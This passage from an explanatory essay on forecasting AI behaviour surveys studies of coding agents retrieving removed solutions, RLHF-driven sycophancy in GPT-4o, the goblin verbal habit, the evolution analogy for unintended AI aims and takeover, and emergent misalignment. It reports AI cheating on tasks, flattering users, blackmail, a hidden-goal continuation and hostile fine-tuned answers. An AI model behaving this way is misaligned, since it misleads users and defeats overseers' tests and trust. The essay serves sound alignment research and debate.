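A model may also look for loopholes that existed in its training but not in its present task. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave agents 20 difficult repairs to large software projects after removing every trace of the official solutions and cutting off the internet. Nearly all of the eight models in the main comparison searched for the solutions anyway, mostly on the harder tasks. Gui argues that they had learned to search during training, in environments where developers had left the answers accessible. This is plausible but unproven, since Gui could not see how the companies had trained the models. Gui also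 counted looking through system folders as a serious form of cheating, so some of the searches may have been ordinary work.

Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui tested separately, did nothing that Gui considered cheating. But according to Rogero, the software company Cursor had an AI model audit 731 of Opus 4.8's runs on a public benchmark, and the auditing model judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution. The two studies used different tasks and definitions, and only Cursor's tasks had existing solutions to find. A forecaster who had read only Gui's results would have badly underestimated how often Opus 4.8 retrieved solutions when they were available.

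## Chatbots trained on human approval

Developers can score a language model by asking people which answers they like, as well as by running automatic tests. This deliberately puts human preferences into the selection criterion. Those preferences influence how the chatbot behaves, much as customers' taste for rye bread influences what bakers sell, so a forecaster has a causal reason to expect it to behave as people would like. That forecast has been right about a good deal, including helpfulness and politeness, but wrong where people's ratings rewarded something they would not have asked for.

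### From ratings to a chatbot

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, so it often failed to do what a user asked. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers to prompts. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

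Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, OpenAI trained the chatbot by reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's number for each answer as the reward, so no person had to read the answers at this stage.

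Only the differences between the reward model's scores matter. If answer A scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and answer B scores *r*<sub>B</sub>, the predicted probability that a contractor will prefer A is 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the contractors' rankings as well as possible, without using the reasons for those rankings.

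A reward model can overrate answers unlike any the contractors saw. OpenAI therefore subtracted a larger penalty from the reward the more the chatbot's answers differed from those of the model that had imitated the contractors.

The method worked well. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with less than a hundredth as many weights as GPT-3. On tasks that called for using only a given text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when prompted to be respectful, though it did no better on two tests of social bias. Contractors who had supplied no training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had, so the model had learned more than the tastes of 40 people. Someone could have predicted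 most of these results from the fact that people like helpful and truthful answers.

Even so, the criterion was not quite what OpenAI wanted. Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors to prioritise helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". The contractors' preferences also differed, and any two agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time.

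### How a mild preference for agreement grows

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should not. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training on ratings makes it worse. In their idealised version of the training, an answer's probability after training is proportional to its probability before training multiplied by e<sup>β*r*</sup>, where *r* is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly the training favours reward over staying close to the original model.

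Suppose a user gives the wrong date for a battle, and the untrained chatbot agrees 30% of the time and otherwise corrects the user. Suppose raters prefer agreement in 60% of comparisons, a lead of 0.4 points. With β at 1, the trained chatbot agrees 39% of the time. With stronger training, at a β of 5, it agrees 76% of the time. If raters had preferred the correction by the same margin, training with β at 5 would have cut agreement to 5%.

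Reward models can favour either agreeing with a user's mistaken belief or correcting it. Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which a user expressed such a belief, and had a model write 64 answers to each that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. They then scored the answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They also tested generating several answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Generating more answers made agreement more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less common on the others. Optimising for these rewards therefore pushed the model towards correcting the mistake on most prompts, though companies' private reward models may behave differently.

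Raters may prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are an important cause, Shapira and colleagues expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, but they have not tested this. OpenAI's contractors mostly judged answers to other people's prompts, but a thumbs-up in ChatGPT comes from the user who asked the question.

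### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and GPT-4o was its default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such models on a mixture of rewards, including rewards for answers that are correct, helpful, safe or popular with users. An update that month added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it more recent data.

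Users' approval then also helped determine which version OpenAI released. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update, and the company ran an A/B test of the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, giving different versions to some of its users and comparing the results. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily.

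*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum essay, describes the usual rule for A/B tests, under which a company releases an update to everyone only if its measurements improve. This selection is itself an optimising process, and it can favour a flattering model even if no reward during training did.

OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. According to OpenAI, some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees, however, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the company had correctly forecast the specific problem. In both accounts, OpenAI released the model because of the favourable user tests. OpenAI's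 release checks included no test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for its models discouraged it.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it said the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious effects, such as validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

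In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first explained the behaviour by saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, it said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that the thumbs-up data had probably made this worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither explanation reports an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

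The April changes cannot fully explain ChatGPT's sycophancy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version, which OpenAI had just restored.

### Whether people rate flattery higher

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. In the other two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply.

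Across the experiments, participants rated the endorsing answers 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also trusted the endorsing chatbot more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. But afterwards they were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

These ratings could reflect a dislike of disapproval more than a liking for flattery, since Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included one. In this study, 500 people talked with three unlabelled chatbots that had the same instructions about tone. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming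 one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

More flattery doesn't always earn more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one OpenAI model: one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy first, and two told to be sycophantic to different degrees. When a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version with no special instructions and 9% for the most sycophantic.

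The researchers then had 200 people discuss three political questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, each with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction at 3.76 with the accurate version and 4.41 with the version that had no special instructions. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the latter version, possibly because the model was already quite sycophantic. Without special instructions, it sided with the user's stated view on 72–80% of the questions in three standard tests, while a neutral model would do so on about 50%.

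Participants may also have rated the accurate version lower because of its tone, which Naveed and Fain did not keep constant. They measured accuracy on different questions from the ones participants discussed, so the result does not show that anyone knowingly preferred a wrong answer. Together, the three studies support OpenAI's view that user ratings can favour agreement, but not a forecast that ratings will make chatbots ever more flattering, because extra flattery eventually stops earning higher ratings.

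### Approval in the moment and on reflection

Someone who has quarrelled with their sister may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that takes their side. A year later, if the two still aren't speaking, that person may wish the chatbot had suggested an apology. The thumbs-up records momentary approval, while the later wish is a considered preference, which people form after learning more about the consequences and having time to think. Training can select for responses that satisfy a considered preference only if that preference affects the ratings.

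People's general statements about what they want from AI differ from how they rate it. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. Ibrahim and colleagues also looked for delayed harms by having people discuss personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. Compared with participants who used a neutral chatbot, those who used an affirming one felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people.

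The effect is small, and the researchers had classed the measure as exploratory. It also does not show that the participants would reject the affirming chatbot on reflection, because a person could know about the downside and still think the comfort outweighs it. The complaints about GPT-4o are similarly ambiguous. Some users may have enjoyed each compliment and then tired of the pattern, or the people who complained in public may have had different tastes from those in the A/B test.

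The developer's goal is different again. In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* said the company was trying to measure long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It also said the company tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Yet HH had done well on daily returns. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, counting return visits can't distinguish them from satisfied users.

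OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A forecaster who relied on OpenAI's stated concern for users' long-term good would have missed this commercial pressure to make the chatbot warmer.

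Developers can try to collect more considered preferences. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), working at OpenAI, tested a method that pairs contested prompts with explicit criteria for a good answer, so that researchers can see why a crowd preferred one answer to another. Scores based on these criteria also predicted rankings that the researchers had not used to build them. Having to state a reason might make some raters notice that they liked an answer mainly because it agreed with them, but people can also invent respectable reasons for a choice they have already made.

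### The goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find this alarming at first, but it investigated when the references became much more common with GPT-5.4.

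ChatGPT then let users choose a personality, including one called "Nerdy". For this personality, OpenAI instructed the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The published parts of the instructions do not mention creatures. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per answer as the rest.

OpenAI had trained the model with a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. The investigators compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, this reward tended to score answers containing either word higher. OpenAI does not say whether people or another model supplied the scores. Either way, the reward represented what OpenAI wanted from the style, whereas the thumbs-up data represented what users liked.

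The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet during training mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. According to OpenAI, a habit learned in one setting can carry over to others, and the company then reinforced the habit by reusing the model's answers as examples for further training, as developers often do. Some of these answers mentioned goblins, so the model learned to mention them more often, and its new answers could enter the next set of examples.

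The evidence for this account is good but circumstantial. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the reward may have favoured their general tone rather than the creatures themselves. OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the reward to see whether the goblins disappeared. Later events do fit the idea that the goblins spread through reused examples. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. Its training examples contained many goblins and gremlins, and the investigators also found an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI resorted to instructing its coding tool, Codex, never to talk about these or other creatures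 unless they were clearly relevant, an instruction quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

Researchers had warned for years that training on approval could produce flattery, and a pessimist might have predicted the GPT-4o episode just by expecting something bad. But hardly anyone had hoped for or feared goblins, so no optimist or pessimist who started from their own preferences would have thought of them.

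Someone reasoning from the selection criterion could have made a vaguer forecast. A reward for a playful style will favour whatever words tend to appear in answers that score as playful, so they could have expected the model to overuse some of those words. Working out which ones required checking the scores, because a description of the style was not enough. OpenAI could have done this before GPT-5.1's release if anyone had thought to compare answers word by word. The company included "goblin" and "gremlin" in its first word count only because a safety researcher had come across a few uses of them and asked for them to be added.

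## Human beings as a product of natural selection

The goblins were a verbal habit, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its models were trying to achieve anything by mentioning them. But an optimising process can also produce something that has aims, meaning results it steers towards even in circumstances that its ancestors never faced or its training never included. Natural selection produced squirrels that store food and humans who plan careers. Their aims need not match the criterion that shaped them or the hopes of anyone watching.

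Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, use humans as a central example of this mismatch in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They conclude that an AI far more capable than any human, if trained with current methods, would have aims that nobody intended and would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Their critics mostly deny that human evolution is a good guide to AI training.

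### What people want and what selection rewarded

Biologists measure success under natural selection by inclusive genetic fitness, which is how many copies of its genes an organism passes on through its own offspring and by helping relatives reproduce. For nearly all of human history, people could not aim at this because they had no concept of a gene.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, uses squirrels to explain why selection tends to produce cruder motives. A squirrel that hid nuts in order to survive the winter and mate in spring would have to understand winter, hunger and mating. Squirrels had to survive winters without such understanding, so selection favoured those with a bare urge to hide nuts. Beavers similarly plug holes when they hear running water, but they ignored visible leaks that researchers had made silent.

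*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) calls urges such as the dislike of bitter tastes "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. They stand in for natural selection. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids a poison that could have killed it. This works as long as bitter things tend to be poisonous.

Human technology has broken several links between what people desire and what helped their ancestors reproduce. Sweetness once indicated ripe fruit or honey, but sucralose tastes intensely sweet and supplies almost no energy. This is the weaker example, since someone who uses sweeteners to stay healthy may lose nothing in reproductive fitness. Contraception is a stronger one because it lets people have sex without having children, which directly prevents the result that made sexual desire spread.

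*A lot of people want kids*, another part of the supplement, reports that births per woman fell in every region of the world between 1950 and 2023. In the most industrialised regions, they fell from roughly three or four to two or fewer. Some of the decline is consistent with natural selection, because parents who expect their children to survive need fewer births, much as a bird can do better with four large eggs than with eight small ones. But a couple needs two children to pass on as many gene copies as the two of them carry, and many couples stop at one child when they could raise three.

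People also neglect much easier ways of spreading their genes. Sperm banks, for example, have to pay donors. In the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares report an informal poll that asked whether people would pay a "shady superbeing" $1 to have a million children born, each with one of the respondent's chromosomes. Of more than 1,500 people, 51.1% accepted, and only 30% did at a price of $10,000. Yudkowsky and Soares equate the offer with having 21,739 children, because a person has 46 chromosomes. But a child gets only 23 from each parent, so the right figure is about 43,000, which makes the refusals more striking. They advise readers not to take the poll too seriously, since the respondents were Yudkowsky's Twitter followers and some may have distrusted the superbeing.

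In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares separates two claims that people often confuse. The first is that humans do not aim at fitness and regularly give it up for other things, which he hopes is uncontroversial. The second is that if an AI valued goodness only in the way humans value fitness, the future would not be good. Evidence from birth rates and sperm banks supports the first claim, but the second needs an argument about AI.

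### From human motives to AI motives

Suppose developers train an AI to paint a barn red. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it might end up liking smooth arm movements, approving looks from the owner or bright colours, and most likely a mixture of many such things. Training rewards the painting, so it does not favour one of these aims over another while they all lead to the same red barn. If the AI later became able to arrange its own surroundings, a liking for approving looks would lead to very different results from a liking for bright colours. Someone who knew only that the developers had trained it to paint barns could not predict which to expect.

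On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares explained the danger using food as an example. A taste for sugar and fat once led people to eat healthily, but then they invented Oreos and Doritos. A small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them became a large one once technology gave them more options. He and Yudkowsky think a chatbot's friendliness could fail in the same way, because it may come from a balance of odd drives that would shift if the system became more intelligent or its surroundings changed.

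They see flattery as an early case. In their account, training does not clearly distinguish being helpful from getting people to say so, and models are learning the latter. That is a reasonable description of GPT-4o, but OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up ratings to the reward, so flattery probably raised the score. The model fit a selection criterion that did not suit people. Contraception fails differently because it lowers fitness, the criterion itself. A closer parallel to contraception is the coding agents that searched for official solutions after Gui had removed them. Searching may have helped them in training but could not help in Gui's tests, though nobody knows whether anything like an aim lay behind it.

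Heylighen doubts that language models have aims of their own. He argues that living things need drives because they die if they stop maintaining themselves, whereas a language model produces text for others and takes its goals from the user's prompt. He concludes that language models have no motive for self-preservation or dominance. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI will have an animal's drives. But a model's goals do not all come from the prompt. In METR's tests, o3 kept planning to cheat even when the prompt asked it not to.

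Besides evolution, the book's argument rests on when unintended aims would appear. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that only foolish developers would be dangerous if every such aim appeared early and were easy to fix. But they expect some to appear only after an AI has become more capable, reconsidered its own aims or built other AIs, when correction may be impossible. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that AI systems will pass through a long middle stage in which they can resist control in some situations but not others, and that developers can find and correct problems during that stage, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. All three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work critics consider dangerous, so they have a stake in the debate, as do Yudkowsky and Soares.

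### Whether AI training works like evolution

Quintin Pope's main objection is that natural selection and AI training adjust different things. Natural selection changes genes, which build a brain and determine what it finds rewarding. The brain then spends decades learning from its surroundings. Whatever a person has learned dies with them unless they pass it on to others. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), Pope estimates that a brain making two adjustments a second would make about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while natural selection would make one. AI training adjusts the model's weights directly, using an algorithm called gradient descent, so it has no such division.

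Pope therefore thinks people misread the human example when they treat the prehistoric savannah as humanity's training and the modern world as a new setting in which the trained system went wrong. People who use contraceptives did not grow up on the savannah; their brains learned in a world that already contained contraceptives and ice cream. Prehistoric and modern humans are more like two separate training runs of the same kind of learner on different data, so comparing them is little help in predicting how one trained AI will behave when its circumstances change. Pope thinks we should expect a wide gap between fitness and human values, because selection could influence those values only indirectly.

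If Pope is right, a person's learning within one lifetime is a better comparison, since it changes the brain's connections directly. Barnett and colleagues argue, for example, that someone raised in a culture that universally condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. This is less reassuring than they intend, because medieval Christians learned that charging interest was a sin, yet some of their bankers still charged it and disguised it as profit on currency exchange.

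*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also from the book's supplement, accepts that natural selection and gradient descent differ but argues that this makes AI less likely to resemble people. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, or 750 megabytes, and much of it is repetitive. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about a thousand times as much space as the genome. Because the genome has so little room, natural selection favoured simple solutions. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and the simplest way to achieve that was to make them good friends. Gradient descent can store a huge number of conversational patterns, so it could produce friendly talk without any friendliness. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to predicting what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

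Friendly conversation therefore doesn't prove friendly aims. But an elaborate imitation of friendliness may still be harder to learn than real friendliness, even if there is room to store it. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that gradient descent also has some bias towards simple solutions, but they do not measure whether that bias favours real friendliness or the imitation.

Pope explains the human taste for ice cream as ordinary learning. Sugar and fat trigger the brain's reward circuits, so people who eat ice cream come to want more. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding AI systems for bad behaviour. Critics replied that this restates the problem. Before anyone had made ice cream, a desire for nourishing food and a desire for sugar and fat would have led to much the same rewards, so rewards alone could not have favoured the better one. Developers can reward the right aim only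 if training includes situations in which the right and wrong aims lead to different behaviour.

### Dogs, tigers and the choice of comparison

Unlike natural selection, developers can deliberately look for such situations. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, an essay responding to the book, therefore compares AI training with breeding dogs. Breeders choose the animals' surroundings and which traits to favour, as developers choose the training text and the rewards. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. Muir's hens could be another example, since they became safer cage-mates when he selected for that.

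The essay also explains why AI training might work better than breeding. A dog's genes cannot contain an idea like "what humans would want from a companion", but a language model learns many such ideas from text, and developers can try to connect them to its behaviour. Developers also control the rewards, whereas evolution fixed the human brain's rewards, which include some for bullying and cheating. The essay still treats a superintelligent dog as potentially unsafe, because it might want perfect owners and replace humans with something that loved dogs more.

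A defender of the book used tigers to answer the comparison with breeding. A tiger's prey can barely tell orange from green, so hunting them did not select against an orange coat, even though it is conspicuous to humans. Developers may likewise miss a dangerous trait that none of their tests can detect. Pug breeders had the same problem when they selected for flat faces and also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Unlike tigers' prey, developers can devise new tests and retrain a model that fails them, but they have to think of the right test first.

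### Counting possible aims

An AI could have unintended aims that people would be happy with, so Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that most of the aims training might produce would be bad for people. Barnett and colleagues quote the book as saying that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Yudkowsky and Soares support this partly with a counting argument. They say that most possible goals related to playing a friendly role would lead to bad results if an AI pursued them hard.

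Belrose and Pope's objection to counting, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, applies here too. Neural networks learn to add, even though most functions that fit their training examples give wrong answers elsewhere. By the same reasoning, the number of aims that would lead an AI to paint a barn is no evidence of which of them training will produce. Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has fundamental aims separate from its behaviour. They think the behaviour probably comes first and people then attribute goals to explain it.

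One reply is that networks generalise so well partly because researchers worked hard to find methods that prevent the failure Belrose and Pope describe. Nobody yet knows how to do the same for aims, so the success with addition may not carry over. This is a fair warning about relying on the example, but the counting argument still fails, because if the reply is right, the training method matters more than the number of possibilities.

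Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play a video game, and it learned an aim they had not intended. The coin in the game always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so going for the coin and going to the right earned the same score. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end of the level. It made this mistake much less often if the coin was somewhere else in a small percentage of the training levels. Counting all the aims compatible with the original levels would not have predicted the mistake or how little data it took to reduce it.

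After the book came out, the defender who had used the tiger example debated this point online with a critic who shares the book's fear of superintelligence. The defender had drawn several very different shapes that all fitted the same few lines, to illustrate how little a test reveals about the system that passes it. The critic objected that gradient descent favours simple functions, so training is more likely to produce some of the shapes than others. The critic thought the real difficulty was that developers may not know which training data would lead to the behaviour they want. The defender accepted that gradient descent has this bias towards simplicity and became slightly less confident, but did not think it was strong enough to remove the danger.

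The exchange did not resolve the main disagreement but made it more useful. Researchers cannot list every aim an AI might have, but they can change the training data and see how a model's behaviour changes in new situations.

### Whether humans count as a success

Jacob Cannell draws the opposite conclusion from the human example. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he argues that intelligence greatly increased the number of human gene copies, which is the measure of success in evolution. More than eight billion humans are alive, compared with a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Cannell says that if intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, we should expect to find traces of species that died out this way, such as the ruins of cities built by elephants' ancestors.

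The missing ruins are weak evidence, because they would also be missing if no other species had ever become intelligent enough to build cities, which seems more likely. Critics also object to Cannell's measure, because a gene variant succeeds under natural selection by becoming more common relative to its rivals, and population growth alone does not do this. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue about Cannell's essay, quotes Soares's earlier argument, which Cannell was answering, that people could now reason about fitness but invented condoms instead. Most of humanity's population growth also took place when sex was much harder to separate from having children, so it is weak evidence of what people do once they have the choice.

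The fall in birth rates may not last. If a strong desire for children is partly heritable, people who have it will leave more descendants, and the desire will become more common. Contraception has changed which motives natural selection favours without ending selection. Whether birth rates recover depends on many generations of selection and on what people invent in the meantime.

Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* (2023) disputes the claim that evolution optimised humans for fitness. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and the traits it favours include sexual desire and attachment to children, which modern people still have. One reader accepted most of the biology but still considered natural selection a reasonable analogy for AI training. The book's argument still holds under Sotala's description, because people can keep a trait after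 it stops having the effect that made it spread.

Human beings would disappoint someone who wanted them to maximise copies of their genes, but not someone who wanted parents to love their children. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a treatment that prevents every illness by replacing all of a child's DNA with other molecular machinery. They expect that many parents would be thrilled, even though it would end their genetic line. They use this to show how little people care about genes, but the parents in the story still care about their child. If developers rewarded an AI for kindness and it came to care about people as those parents care about their child, its indifference to the reward would not matter. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to care about some distorted substitute for kindness instead, but the story cannot establish that it would.

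### How far one example can go

Humans show that an optimising process does not always give its products its own criterion as their aim. One example is enough to show this, but not to estimate how often products' aims differ from the criterion or by how much. Yudkowsky and Soares also chose humans because the difference is so easy to see in their case, and someone who started with dogs would expect a smaller one. They also say that if evolution started again from something like a jellyfish, it would almost certainly not produce human values again. This supports their claim that aims are hard to predict, but it also makes the human outcome a poor guide to the aims of AI.

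The human example does not show whether a gap will be for better or worse, either. Selection for gene copies led to friendship, love and a sense of beauty, which Yudkowsky and Soares value far more than gene copies. An AI's habits could likewise be better than the criterion it works under. When Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in Vaid's experiments, it gave up a passing score and did what its users would have wanted.

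Evidence about the gap in AI systems has to come from AI systems. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that these systems have alien drives that mostly coincide with helpfulness. Their examples include Claude Opus 4 using blackmail, another Claude model cheating on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are human behaviour and therefore count against alien drives. They may be right about where the behaviour comes from, but behaviour can be human without being what the developers wanted. The examples are therefore better evidence that a gap exists than that the systems' drives are alien.

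The two sides also disagree about how much ordinary good behaviour proves. Yudkowsky and Soares give it little weight, because developers trained the models until they sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues respond that, by the same reasoning, one could suspect that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. But people trust coworkers partly because they know from long experience what other humans tend to want, and they have no such experience with AI. Good behaviour is better evidence when it continues in situations unlike those in training, especially when a model would gain by behaving badly.

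## Language models that learned from human writing

Asking what a person would do is a poor way to forecast natural selection, because no person is involved. The question is more relevant to a language model, which is pretrained to predict what people wrote, because what people write depends on what they know, want and feel. Yudkowsky argues that expecting human-like results from a process requires a causal link of this kind, so language models are the best case for such forecasts.

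In an example from Anthropic, a model that had only been pretrained completed a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. A model that represents David's ambition in some usable form will predict such stories better than one that doesn't, so pretraining will favour it.

### How training picks out a character

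Anthropic's persona selection account, published in February 2026, builds on this idea. In pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with. Even without the later training, developers could get a rudimentary assistant by giving a pretrained model fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant and letting it continue in the same way.

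The account predicts that each answer training encourages will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would have given that answer in the same situation. For example, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it later stated that the United States had 38 states. People who used those names mostly lived in the nineteenth century, when the country did have 38 states.

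In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. It uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default.

The character need not be human or pleasant, however. When researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, using words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock aim of dangerous AIs in stories. Anthropic finds it extremely implausible that any later training had rewarded this goal. A forecaster who knew the stories might have thought of paperclips, but one who asked "What would I be hiding?" would not have. The persona selection account therefore supports basing forecasts on what people have written about such characters, but not on what the forecaster would do or would like.

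### Insecure code and hostile answers

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models, which means they trained them further on a small set of examples. In these examples, an assistant wrote code with security holes that the user had not asked for, and gave no warning. According to *Conditional misalignment* by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), the resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

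*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a Chinese coding model. It did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The persona selection account explains this contrast well. A programmer who slips security holes into a customer's work is probably malicious or careless, while one who writes them for a class is being helpful.

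The result was easier to explain afterwards than to predict. Before publishing, Betley's team asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and those researchers rated the actual ones highly surprising. Anthropic named its account a year later, but it credits the general idea to writers going back to 2022, so the idea was already available to the researchers surveyed. It had not led most of them to expect hostility from a model trained on bad code.

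Evidence from inside the models is harder to dismiss as hindsight. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of models before and after such fine-tuning. They found that one pattern, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, controlled the hostile behaviour more strongly than any other. GPT-4o behaved worse when they strengthened this pattern and better when they suppressed it. Anthropic points out that the same pattern is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a type of character that the model had already learned from human writing.

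Emergently misaligned models give misaligned answers only some of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sport, on 168 questions about other subjects, with eight answers to each. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%. Someone who expected a consistently malicious character would have been wrong about most of the answers.

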